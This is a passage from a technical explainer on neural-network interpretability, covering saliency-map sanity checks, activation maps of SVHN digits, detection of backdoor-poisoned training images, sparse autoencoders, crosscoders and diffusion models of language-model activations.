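(x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

The values assigned to the pixels add up to the difference in score between the picture and the baseline, which is 3.89 for the dark 1 and a blank sheet. However, any pixel that equals the baseline gets a value of zero, including the blank pixels on either side of the 1, even though ink there would weaken the answer.

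Grad-CAM starts from the last convolutional layer. It averages the gradient of the score over each channel A_k to get a weight α_k, adds up the channels using these weights, and sets negative results to zero:

ReLU(Σ α_k A_k)

The result has the same spatial resolution as the layer. For Pardo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, it would be an 8 × 8 grid of values over a 32 × 32 pixel image.

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in the same paper as that classifier's design. It changes the backward calculation so that every ReLU unit blocks negative gradients. The resulting maps have crisp outlines that make them look convincing.

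### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on what a classifier has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

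Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation showed no change in the first test, even when every weight was random. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an edge detector, which uses no classifier, produces very similar images. Someone using guided backpropagation to debug a classifier might therefore be seeing only the edges in the picture.

With random weights, the integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and its strongest pixels were much the same, but their signs no longer matched the original. The outline remains because of the factor x_i − x̄_i in the method's formula. Similarly, multiplying a handwritten digit by random numbers leaves the strokes visible because the background stays zero.

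Later studies have questioned how to interpret these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the data. Guided backpropagation passes when the pictures contain several objects and only one of them determines the label. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Binder and colleagues that maps can stay deceptively similar because some structure from the input survives the randomisation.

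The result of a randomisation test can also depend on the similarity score. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the top 10% of patches in one kind of map overlapped by only 0.109 before and after full randomisation, about what chance would give. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that the map had failed the test. Cosine similarity can be high for two smooth maps with only positive values, even when their peaks differ. For example, it is 0.998 for the maps (1.1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1.1).

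Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both and still be uninformative for practical tasks.

A deletion test measures the effect of the marked pixels more directly, by removing patches of a picture in order of saliency and recording how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) applied this test to a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans, using 116 test samples. The table gives the average confidence during deletion, so lower is better.

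| How patches were removed | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced with black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| Replaced with white | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Replaced with the scan's darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Left out of the calculation | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method did clearly better than a random order, probably because the patches looked like nothing in the training data. Leaving the patches out of the transformer's calculation produced a large difference. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. But Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places every time, which suggests the ranking is more stable than they conclude. The classifier was only 57% accurate, and the ranking may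 differ for better ones.

Another common test checks whether a saliency map highlights the object that people have marked in the picture. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger models don't consistently score better on such tests. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains why a good score may mean little. People can mark where a horse is, but not which pixels the classifier relied on. If the classifier recognises horses by the fence behind them, a correct saliency map highlights the fence and scores badly. Existing tests can therefore expose a bad saliency method, but they can't confirm that a particular map is right.

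### Light and dark digits in SVHN

The best example of a discovery from an activation map comes from Rauber and colleagues, who plotted the last hidden layer for 2,000 SVHN test pictures. Each digit seemed to form two groups, especially with the convolutional network. When they looked at the pictures, they found that one group had dark digits on light backgrounds and the other had light digits on dark backgrounds. They knew of no earlier report of this pattern, although hundreds of publications had used the dataset.

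Whether a digit is lighter or darker than its background doesn't affect which digit it is, so Rauber and colleagues expected the classifiers to do better without this difference. They converted the pictures to greyscale, blurred them slightly and applied the Sobel operator, an edge filter that measures how steeply the brightness changes at each pixel. The filter keeps only the size of the change, so the edge of a light stroke, where the brightness might rise from 0.2 to 0.9, looks the same as the edge of a dark stroke, where it might fall from 0.9 to 0.2.

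They then trained the same two network designs on the filtered pictures.

| Network | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, filtered pictures | Gain in points | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 77.38% | 81.34% | 3.96 | 1,030 |
| Convolutional | 93.76% | 94.41% | 0.65 | 169 |

The double groups disappeared from the new maps, and the neighbourhood hit rose by 9.06 points for the perceptron and 1.43 for the convolutional network. The gains in accuracy differed partly because the convolutional network had fewer errors to begin with. The filter eliminated about 18% of the perceptron's errors and 10% of the convolutional network's. Rauber and colleagues also note that the filter does much the same thing as a convolutional layer, so the convolutional network needed it less.

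The experiment does not prove that the split itself was holding the classifiers back. The filter also removes colour and gradual changes in lighting, and removing either could explain part of the gain. Inverting the dark digits and changing nothing else would be a more direct test. Researchers already knew that evening out local contrast, a different step, sometimes improves results on SVHN. The map suggested a reason this kind of preparation helps.

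No single saliency map could have shown the split. Suppose a classifier gives every picture x the same score as its negative, 1 − x:

S(1 − x) = S(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

∇S(1 − x) = −∇S(x)

where ∇S is the list of gradients for all the pixels. The saliency maps of a light digit and its dark counterpart then have opposite signs but the same sizes. Saliency maps often show only the sizes, and in that case the two maps are identical. Yet the two pictures may activate quite different hidden units, such as unit 460, which responded mostly to 3s on a light background.

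A saliency map that keeps the signs would show that brighter strokes help the classifier on one picture and hurt it on the other. But it would not show that the last hidden layer separates the two kinds of picture, because that depends on the distances between many activation vectors.

### Wrong labels and poisoned data

Rauber and colleagues also plotted 2,000 SVHN training pictures. The convolutional network had misclassified only two of them, and one of those two had the wrong label. A list of training errors would also have revealed the mislabeled picture, so the map added little here. Map positions are more useful for explaining errors. For example, one misclassified 9 was next to the group of dark 2s, and a dark border beside the digit made it look like a malformed 2.

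A list of a classifier's errors doesn't help when the classifier has learned the wrong labels. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small trigger, such as a grey pixel in a fixed place, to training pictures from several classes and relabels them all as one target class. The classifier learns to predict the target class whenever the trigger is present. Its predictions for the poisoned training pictures then match their false labels, so these pictures don't appear among its errors.

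A saliency map can expose the trigger only if someone examines a picture that contains it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows this with a classifier for sheep and cows that had learned to rely on an artificial patch in its training pictures. The classifier often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not explain these errors because the patch was not in the test pictures.

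Hidden activations make it possible to search the whole training set for poisoned pictures. The classifier gives a poisoned picture the same label as an ordinary picture of the target class, but for different reasons, so their activations may differ. Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, therefore divides the last-layer activations of each class into two clusters and checks for signs that one contains poisoned pictures, such as the cluster being unusually small.

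Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, describe a related method called Spectral Signature. For each class, it finds the direction v along which the activation vectors vary most, and gives each picture the score

τ = ((a − ā) · v)²

where a is the picture's activation vector in the chosen layer and ā is the class average. The user removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains the classifier again.

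Suppose a class has 95 ordinary pictures at position 0 along v and five poisoned ones at position 10. The average is 0.5, so the ordinary pictures score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25. But if half the pictures are poisoned, the average is 5 and every picture scores 25, so the scores don't separate poisoned pictures from ordinary ones.

The SVHN digits pose another problem for both methods. Each digit class naturally falls into light and dark groups, so dividing it into two clusters could simply separate those groups, and the direction of greatest variation might reflect the same contrast instead of a trigger. Someone still has to look at the pictures to decide whether a group is harmful.

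Anders and colleagues also tried Spectral Signature on accidental shortcuts in the training data, known as Clever Hans artefacts. These were harder to detect than backdoors. A poisoned picture usually stands out because it shows an object from another class, but a picture with an accidental artefact belongs to its class and also contains valid evidence for it.

### One picture or many, pixels or activations

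Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues call attribution methods "inherently local" and plot the activations of their telescope classifier instead. This changes both the number of pictures under study and whether the method describes pixels or activations. The table separates these two changes.

| | Pixels | Hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| One picture | Gradient map, integrated gradients | One picture's activation vector, ClaDec |
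| Many pictures | Spectral relevance analysis | Activation map, Spectral Signature |

Grad-CAM is between the two columns because it uses activations to mark regions of a picture. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also separates these questions. It classifies explanations by whether they concern one picture, a class or the whole model, and separately by their form.

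Finding the split in SVHN required many images, but perhaps not activations, since a plot of the raw pixels might also have separated light backgrounds from dark ones. Only the activations could show that the trained classifier still kept the two groups apart in its last hidden layer.

### Clustering saliency maps

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups the saliency maps of a whole dataset, which lets researchers study many pictures without an activation map. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*.

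They make the saliency maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the units of the layer below, then repeats this for each layer down to the pixels. Unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) · R_j

where R_j is the relevance of unit j in the layer above and z_ij is the amount that unit i contributes to unit j. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5. The total stays the same in every layer, so the pixel values add up to the original score.

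SpRAy shrinks these maps to a common size, links each map to the most similar ones, and divides the resulting network into clusters. A person then examines each cluster to find out what the classifier relies on there.

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in a corner. A Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural design, relied mainly on the tag to recognise these horses. Cutting out the tag weakened its prediction considerably, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. A neural network trained on the same photographs focused on the horse and rider, and its prediction barely changed when the tag was removed.

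The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual saliency maps. SpRAy then grouped the horse photographs by what the Fisher vector classifier relied on: the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in an upright photograph, or a tag in a wide one.

The aeroplane photographs are better evidence for the value of clustering. The neural network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded the edges of each photograph. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected saliency maps for all 20 classes without noticing this. They found it only when they clustered the maps, and then confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

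Combining saliency maps can reveal patterns across a dataset, but a few individual maps are much less reliable. If a shortcut occurs in 20% of a class's pictures, a random sample of ten will miss it 11% of the time. If it occurs in 1%, a sample of 100 will miss it 37% of the time. Delzer and Bender (2026) likewise warn in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a classifier's explanations can look valid for many pictures simply because those pictures don't contain the shortcut.

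SpRAy can also use the relevance of hidden units instead of pixels. Delzer and Bender recommend this when two features cover the same part of a picture, such as a background texture and a colour cast. A pixel map can't separate them, but the classifier may process them in different channels. Relevance also accounts for each unit's contribution to the output, so a cluster of relevance maps is more closely tied to that output than a cluster on an activation map.

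In a simple demonstration, Delzer and Bender coloured half of the 0s in MNIST red and left all the other digits white. SpRAy produced two clear clusters, one of 0s that the classifier recognised by colour and one of those it recognised by shape. On harder datasets, it struggled with complex features and with groups of very unequal size. The second problem is serious because the pictures that expose a shortcut are often rare.

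Anders and colleagues extended SpRAy to ImageNet, where inspecting the clusters of every class would take too long. They ranked the classes by how clearly their clusters separate, so that a person can start with the most suspicious. A low rank means only that the clusters in a class don't separate clearly.

### Testing whether a group affects the output

Pictures grouped together on an activation map may share a feature that doesn't affect the classifier's answer. For example, the map puts light and dark 3s in different groups, but the classifier usually gives them the same answer.

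Wan and colleagues distinguish methods that find associations from methods that intervene, meaning that they change something and observe the result. Cutting the source tag out of a horse photograph is an intervention on the picture. Anders and colleagues developed a way to intervene on the activations. They find a direction v, with length 1, that separates activation vectors with an artefact from those without it. They then replace each vector a with

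h(a) = a − v (v · (a − z))

where z is the average of the vectors without the artefact. This moves every picture to the same position along v and leaves the other directions unchanged. If v = (1, 0), z = (2, 5) and a = (7, 4), the new vector is (2, 4). The rest of the classifier then calculates its answer from the new vector.

Anders and colleagues designed this step to correct a classifier, but it could also test a group on an activation map. For SVHN, v would be the direction from the light 3s to the dark 3s in the last hidden layer. If the classifier's answers stay the same when this difference is removed, the split has little direct effect on the output. The map would be used only to choose the two groups, since v has to be computed from the full activation vectors.

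A change in the answers would be harder to interpret. The method assumes that everything else the classifier needs lies at right angles to v. Delzer and Bender warn that this may not hold, especially with small datasets. Removing the difference between light and dark digits might then also remove some information about their shape.

### Turning activations back into pictures

The 2019 activation atlas makes an activation map easier to read by replacing its points with images. It divides the map into a grid, averages the activation vectors in each cell, and generates an image for each cell that would produce a vector similar to the average. The images show textures and parts of objects.

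In one example, the atlas showed baseball-like features among those that supported the answer "great white shark". The researchers pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the classifier changed its answer to great white shark. This intervention gave much stronger evidence than the atlas alone. The atlas's generated images need such checks because the average of several activation vectors may not correspond to any real picture.

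ClaDec produces an image from the activations of a single picture. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) freeze a classifier and train a decoder to reconstruct each picture from one layer's activations. The reconstruction can include only those details of the picture that the layer has kept.

A reconstruction can also lose detail because the decoder is imperfect. Schneider and Vlachos therefore train a reference autoencoder with the same design, except that its encoder learns to preserve the picture rather than classify it. If a detail is missing from both reconstructions, the decoder may have lost it. If it is missing only from ClaDec's, the classifier probably discarded it.

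On Fashion-MNIST, ClaDec's reconstructions of handbags lost the exact shades of grey and took on a more typical shape, while the reference reconstructions kept the shades. One misclassified sandal already looked like a sneaker when ClaDec reconstructed it from the third-to-last layer, although the reference still showed a sandal. A saliency map could mark the pixels that led to the mistake, but it could not show this gradual change from one kind of shoe to another.

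Schneider and Vlachos also trained new classifiers on the reconstructions, to find out how useful they were for recognising the clothes.

| Layer, counted from the end | Reconstruction error, ClaDec | Reconstruction error, reference | Accuracy, ClaDec | Accuracy, reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6 | 8.48 | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| 3 | 4.56 | 3.63 | 87.7% | 86.3% |
| 5 | 1.93 | 1.87 | 87.8% | 87.5% |

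ClaDec's reconstructions were less accurate copies but led to better classification, which Schneider and Vlachos take as a sign that the reconstructions capture what matters to the original classifier. The last layer's result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because that layer has only ten numbers, one for each class. Its reconstructions are therefore based on the original classifier's answer, which a new classifier can learn to recover from them. In the fifth layer from the end, the difference in accuracy was smaller than the variation between runs.

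The decoder's training also affects what people see. When Schneider and Vlachos trained it only to preserve the class, accuracy rose from 88.2% to 90.3%, but the reconstruction error rose from 7.5 to 285.5 and the reconstructed clothes became unrecognisable.

A similar decoder could extend the activation maps of Pardo and colleagues by turning one layer's part of a decoded activation vector into a picture. The picture could show what kind of digit the classifier associates with each part of the map, although it would contain the errors of both decoders.

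## Sparse codes and generative models of activations

The two numbers in an activation map's code mean nothing by themselves, since another training run could rotate or reshape the map. Most autoencoders that researchers now train on activations are instead sparse autoencoders. Their codes have more entries than the activation vector, but only a few are active for any one input. Researchers hope each entry will stand for one feature that a person can name, such as stripes or a parrot.

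### Three features in two units

Suppose a classifier has only two hidden units but needs to represent three features of a digit: a loop, an upright stroke and a crossbar. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane of the two units, with the directions 120° apart. The table shows the activations, how well they match each direction (the dot product), and the sparse code, which sets negative dot products to zero.

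| Feature present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Match with loop, stroke, crossbar | Sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.0, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Stroke | −0.50 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1.0, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Crossbar | −0.50 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1.0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Loop and stroke | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1.0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Each entry of the sparse code stands for a single feature, unlike either unit. The decoder multiplies each entry by its direction and adds the results, which reproduces the activations exactly for the first three rows.

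A narrow code for two units has only one number and has to merge some of these features. If each feature can be faint or strong, the activations form three line segments that meet at zero. The code maps these segments onto a line, where they can leave the meeting point in only two directions, so at least two overlap. A faint stroke might then get the same code as a faint crossbar.

The wide code works only if the features rarely occur together. When the loop and the stroke occur together, they partly cancel and the encoder finds each at half strength. When all three features occur together, they cancel completely and look like a blank picture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this arrangement of features superposition. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when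 all five were often present, but could keep more, with some interference, when each feature was rare.

The usual training objective adds a penalty on the size of the code to the reconstruction error:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

In the example, the three directions add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (6, 5, 5) all decode to a loop. All three have the same reconstruction error, but their penalty sums are 1, 4 and 16, so training favours the first, which has one active entry.

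The penalty also makes active entries too small. For a loop of strength 1, the best value of its entry is 1 − λ/2. Many recent designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the K largest entries.

### Results on vision models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. To test whether each entry of the sparse code responds to one kind of picture, they used a separate vision model to measure the similarity of every pair of pictures. They then averaged these similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both pictures activate the entry strongly. An average of 1 means the entry responds only to near-identical pictures.

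The best original unit scored 0.01 in every layer tested. With a code no wider than the layer, the best entry scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the design. With a code 64 times as wide, the best entry scored 1.00, although a wider code also has more chances to produce one high-scoring entry. About 90% of the entries in a code of the original width scored higher than the original units.

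People mostly agreed with the score. When they saw the 16 strongest pictures for each of two entries, they chose the higher-scoring set as more focused in 79.0% of cases, and in 93.5% when the scores differed by more than 0.8.

However, the score is low for units that are partly active for most pictures. It first rescales each unit's activations to run from 0 to 1. Suppose 1% of the pictures show koalas, all alike, and no other pictures resemble each other. After rescaling, an entry at 1 for koalas and 0 for everything else scores 1. A unit at 1 for koalas, 0 for a handful of other pictures and 0.5 for all the rest scores about 0.0004, even though the same pictures activate it most strongly. Part of the gap between 0.01 and 0.57 may therefore come from sparsity itself.

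The baseline in this comparison is also easy to beat, because the original "units" are mostly entries of the running vector that CLIP's layers read and update. No activation function acts on those entries one at a time, so there is little reason for each to match a concept.

Sparser codes reconstruct activations less accurately. The autoencoder explained 31.3% of the variance in CLIP's last layer with one active entry, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50.

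Researchers can also test an entry by changing its value and observing the effect, which an activation map allows less directly. Pach and colleagues connected their autoencoder to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures using CLIP's activations. They gave LLaVA a blank white picture, asked for a love poem and raised the value of an entry that responds to pencils. The poem shifted towards pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils.

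They repeated this with 1,000 entries and one-word answers, and measured how similar each answer was to the pictures that activate the entry. The intervention raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of pictures and class names scored 0.185 and correct pairs scored 0.283, so the average moved from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way between the random and correct scores.

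### Autoencoders that read several layers

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on every layer of a language model. They treated each layer's vector as a separate example, as Fernando and Guitchounts later did with a two-number code. They expected an entry of the sparse code to switch on at some layer and stay on in later layers. Over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), many entries were active at several layers. But for any one token, an entry was often active at only one layer, which varied from token to token.

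The crosscoder is closer to the joined vectors of Pardo and colleagues. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define its shared code and its copy of each layer as

z = ReLU(Σ_l E_l h_l + b)

ĥ_l = D_l z + b_l

Here E_l and D_l are the encoder and decoder weights for layer l. The crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder on the joined vector, except that its penalty multiplies each entry by the sum of the lengths of the directions that entry adds in each layer. If a feature's directions have lengths 3 and 4 in two layers, the multiplier is 7, whereas the length of the joined direction would be √(3² + 4²) = 5. The crosscoder's penalty therefore discourages spreading a feature over layers where it isn't needed, and makes the loss comparable with that of separate autoencoders.

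Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate autoencoders on an 18-layer language model, after scaling the layers so that all contributed about equally. With the same total number of entries, the crosscoder had a lower loss because it didn't repeat the same feature at every layer. But at large compute budgets, it needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

Most of its features were strongest in one layer and weakened, often gradually, in the layers before and after it. They also changed direction from layer to layer, and a single dictionary shared by all layers can't represent that change.

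These lengths show which layers a feature writes to, but not which layers determine whether it is active. *fmxcoders* tests this more directly by setting one layer's activations to zero, measuring the relative change in an entry, and repeating this for each layer. The sum of the changes is then divided by the largest one. If one layer changes an entry by 80%, two others change it by 40% each and the rest have no effect, the result is 1.6/0.8 = 2. On eight layers of the language model Pythia-410M, a standard crosscoder averaged about 2, although the same calculation on decoder lengths gave more than 7.

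The same test would also work for the two-number map. To see whether a few layers determine the map, one could replace the MNIST classifier's hidden activations with their averages, one layer at a time, and measure how far the points move.

The proposed remedy is to have the layers share some of their weights and to withhold a random 5% of the layers from the encoder during training, while still requiring all layers to be reconstructed. The table shows the average F1 score, in percent, for predicting a text's category from single entries across six tasks.

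| Language model | Separate autoencoders | Standard crosscoder | Shared weights | Shared weights and missing layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

On three of the four models, reading all the layers together made a standard crosscoder much worse than separate autoencoders. Sharing weights more than made up for the loss. But on Pythia-410M, sharing weights alone did not make entries depend on more layers. Only the version with missing layers did, and it scored lower. An entry that draws on many layers is therefore not always a better detector. Each figure comes from a single training run.

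*ReSAE* (2026) does the opposite and removes what the layers share. It predicts each selected layer from the previous one with a linear formula and trains a separate autoencoder on the remainder. If the formula predicts an activation of 7 and the real value is 7.5, the autoencoder receives only 0.5. Each code is meant to describe what is new at its layer.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

One objection to sparse autoencoders is that their reconstructions damage the model too much. Bushnaq (2024), in a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting a leading sparse autoencoder at one layer reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Studying how features interact across layers requires several autoencoders at once, which can increase the damage.

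Leo Gao, who has built large sparse autoencoders, replied that he basically agreed but that it also matters how well people can explain when an entry is active. Neel Nanda answered that the conversion to computing is hard to do correctly, and guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful anyway.

The results of Lawson and colleagues show why explained variance is a poor substitute for this test. Their autoencoder for Pythia-70M left 9.7% of the variance unexplained and raised the model's loss by 0.565. Their autoencoder for Llama 3.2 3B left 29.9% unexplained but raised the loss by only 0.347.

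A newer objection, from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), is that sparse autoencoders solve a problem that hardly exists, because most hidden units are readable without a second network. Early evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its units responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and its last layer had almost no units that people could interpret. Cammarata, who had helped to find some of that evidence, now blames the network's architecture and weak tools. After changing the model's design but not its size or training data, he found 99–100% of the last layer's units easy to interpret.

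Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of unit "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a unit) have one main role, another 7% have two related roles, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary, and he notes that they depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how a single role is defined.

The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, reports that units are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. In the study, removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%, according to a forum reply by testingthewaters (2026), *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. The commenter praises the work but cautions that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

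Pach and colleagues' score of 0.01 doesn't contradict Cammarata's findings, because they mostly studied the running vector between layers and he studied units with an activation function. An ordinary image classifier's hidden units are the kind Cammarata studied, so for a small classifier it makes sense to look at the units themselves before training a sparse autoencoder.

### Diffusion models of activations

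A sparse autoencoder represents an activation vector as a sum of a few directions. A generative model learns which vectors are likely, without being restricted to such sums. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on one billion activation vectors from language models. For their main results, they used one middle layer of each language model and treated every token separately.

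In training, they mix a real vector z_0 with random noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t) z_0 + t ε

where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise), and train a network to predict the difference ε − z_0 from the mixture. To generate a new vector, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. For a single activation of 2 and noise of −1, the difference is −3, and subtracting it from −1 gives back 2. In practice many real vectors could have produced the same mixture, so the network predicts an average difference and needs several steps.

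Luo and colleagues compared the results with real activations using the Fréchet distance. It describes each set of vectors by its means, variances and covariances. For a single unit, it is

(μ_1 − μ_2)² + (σ_1 − σ_2)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each set. Two sets with the same mean and standard deviations of 2 and 1 are at a distance of 1.

| Language model | Two sets of real activations | Diffusion samples | Sparse autoencoder reconstructions |
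|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

The diffusion samples were much closer to real activations than the sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were on the smaller model, and slightly closer on the larger one. Generating samples was also the harder task, since the autoencoder started from real vectors. But the Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances. Random draws from a normal distribution with the right means and covariances would score about as well as real activations, even if the real ones formed separate clusters, so the distance alone can't show that a diffusion model has learned such clusters.

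The other measure is the rise in the language model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the loss rose by 0.051 with the diffusion model and by 0.198 with the sparse autoencoder. If the logarithms are natural, these rises mean the typical probability of the correct token falls by 5% and 18%.

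This comparison favours the diffusion model because its "reconstruction" starts from an equal mixture of the real vector and noise, which keeps a weakened version of every activation. The sparse autoencoder has to reconstruct the vector from a few active entries. A person can read those entries, whereas the noisy mixture is no easier to read than the original vector.

Luo and colleagues also looked for interpretable units inside the diffusion model. For each of 113 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it concerns a baseball player, they found the single unit whose value best predicted the answer. The table gives the average AUROC.

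| Source of the single number | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder entry | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Entry of the layer's output | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Hidden unit inside the layer | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Unit of the diffusion model | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The language model's own hidden units did better than the sparse autoencoder on both models, which supports Cammarata. The diffusion model did best, but a person still has to search its many units for the right one.

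The most practical use of a diffusion model of activations so far is to repair altered ones. Adding a direction to an activation vector can make a language model write more positively, but a large addition produces a vector unlike any real one and garbled text. Luo and colleagues add noise to the altered vector, then use the diffusion model to remove the noise. This keeps the text more fluent at the same strength of effect. They suggest that a high diffusion loss could also flag unusual activations. For image classifiers, that would be an alternative to reconstruction error for finding strange inputs.

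The diffusion models take a lot of computing to train. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the largest had 3.3 billion parameters, and the longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100 processor. Halving the gap between the loss and its estimated minimum takes about 60 times as much computing.

### Codes that preserve differences in output

The autoencoders described so far try to copy activations. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, train an encoder so that the distance between two codes matches a chosen distance between the inputs. In their main version, this is the Hellinger distance between the model's output probabilities p and q:

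d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

In the small example network, the outputs for the dark 1 and the faint 1 are (0.96, 0.04) and (0.92, 0.08), which are 0.06 apart. The outputs for the dark 1 and the ring 0 are 0.80 apart, or 13 times as far. The same ratio for their activation vectors is only 7.5, so a code based on outputs would place the two 1s closer together, relative to the 0, than a code based on activations would.

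Oozeer and colleagues use the code to move a language model's activations gradually from one answer to another, for example from Monday to Thursday. A straight line between two codes corresponds to a curve in activation space that follows how the outputs change, whereas a straight line between two activation vectors can pass through vectors that the model never produces. An earlier method drew such curves through the average activations for each answer, which required labelled examples and a known order, such as the circle of weekdays. The new method needs only a list of possible answers.

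On arithmetic with weekdays, months, letters and ages, the method reached the intended answer in all four tasks and gave it 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability as the better of the older methods did. Its intermediate outputs were more natural for the 7 weekdays and 12 months, but less so for the 22 letters and 91 ages. The geometry may therefore be harder to learn when there are many possible answers.

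An activation map based on this design would show which classes get similar outputs from the classifier. But it couldn't show that the activations form groups by themselves, because training would arrange the codes by output.

### Readability, losses and cost

The table compares these designs with the two-number autoencoder. The weight counts are estimates for the MNIST classifier's 2,400 activations, assuming a sparse code with four entries per unit and a small diffusion model like that of Luo and colleagues.

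| Design | What a person can read | What it loses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-number autoencoder | A picture's place among all the others | Most differences within a class | 1.1 million weights |
| Sparse autoencoder | A short list of features, once someone has named them | Weak features and anything that is not a sum of directions | 46 million weights, plus the work of naming up to 9,600 entries |
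| Diffusion model | Little without further analysis | Little detail, but it provides no compact code | More than 500 million weights and a very large dataset |
| Geometry-aware autoencoder | Which inputs produce similar outputs, and paths between them | Differences that don't affect the chosen outputs | Output distances between many pairs of inputs |

The amount of training data a model needs matters as much as its number of weights. Luo and colleagues trained their diffusion model on a billion vectors, but MNIST has only 60,000 training pictures, so a model as large as theirs would probably memorise the digits' activations. A two-number map is the only one of these designs that a person can take in at a glance. A sparse code can explain why two groups on that map differ by showing which entries are active in one group but not the other.

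### Translating activations into text

A code can also consist of words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other turns the description back into a vector. The training uses trial and error to make the reconstructed vector as close as possible to the original.

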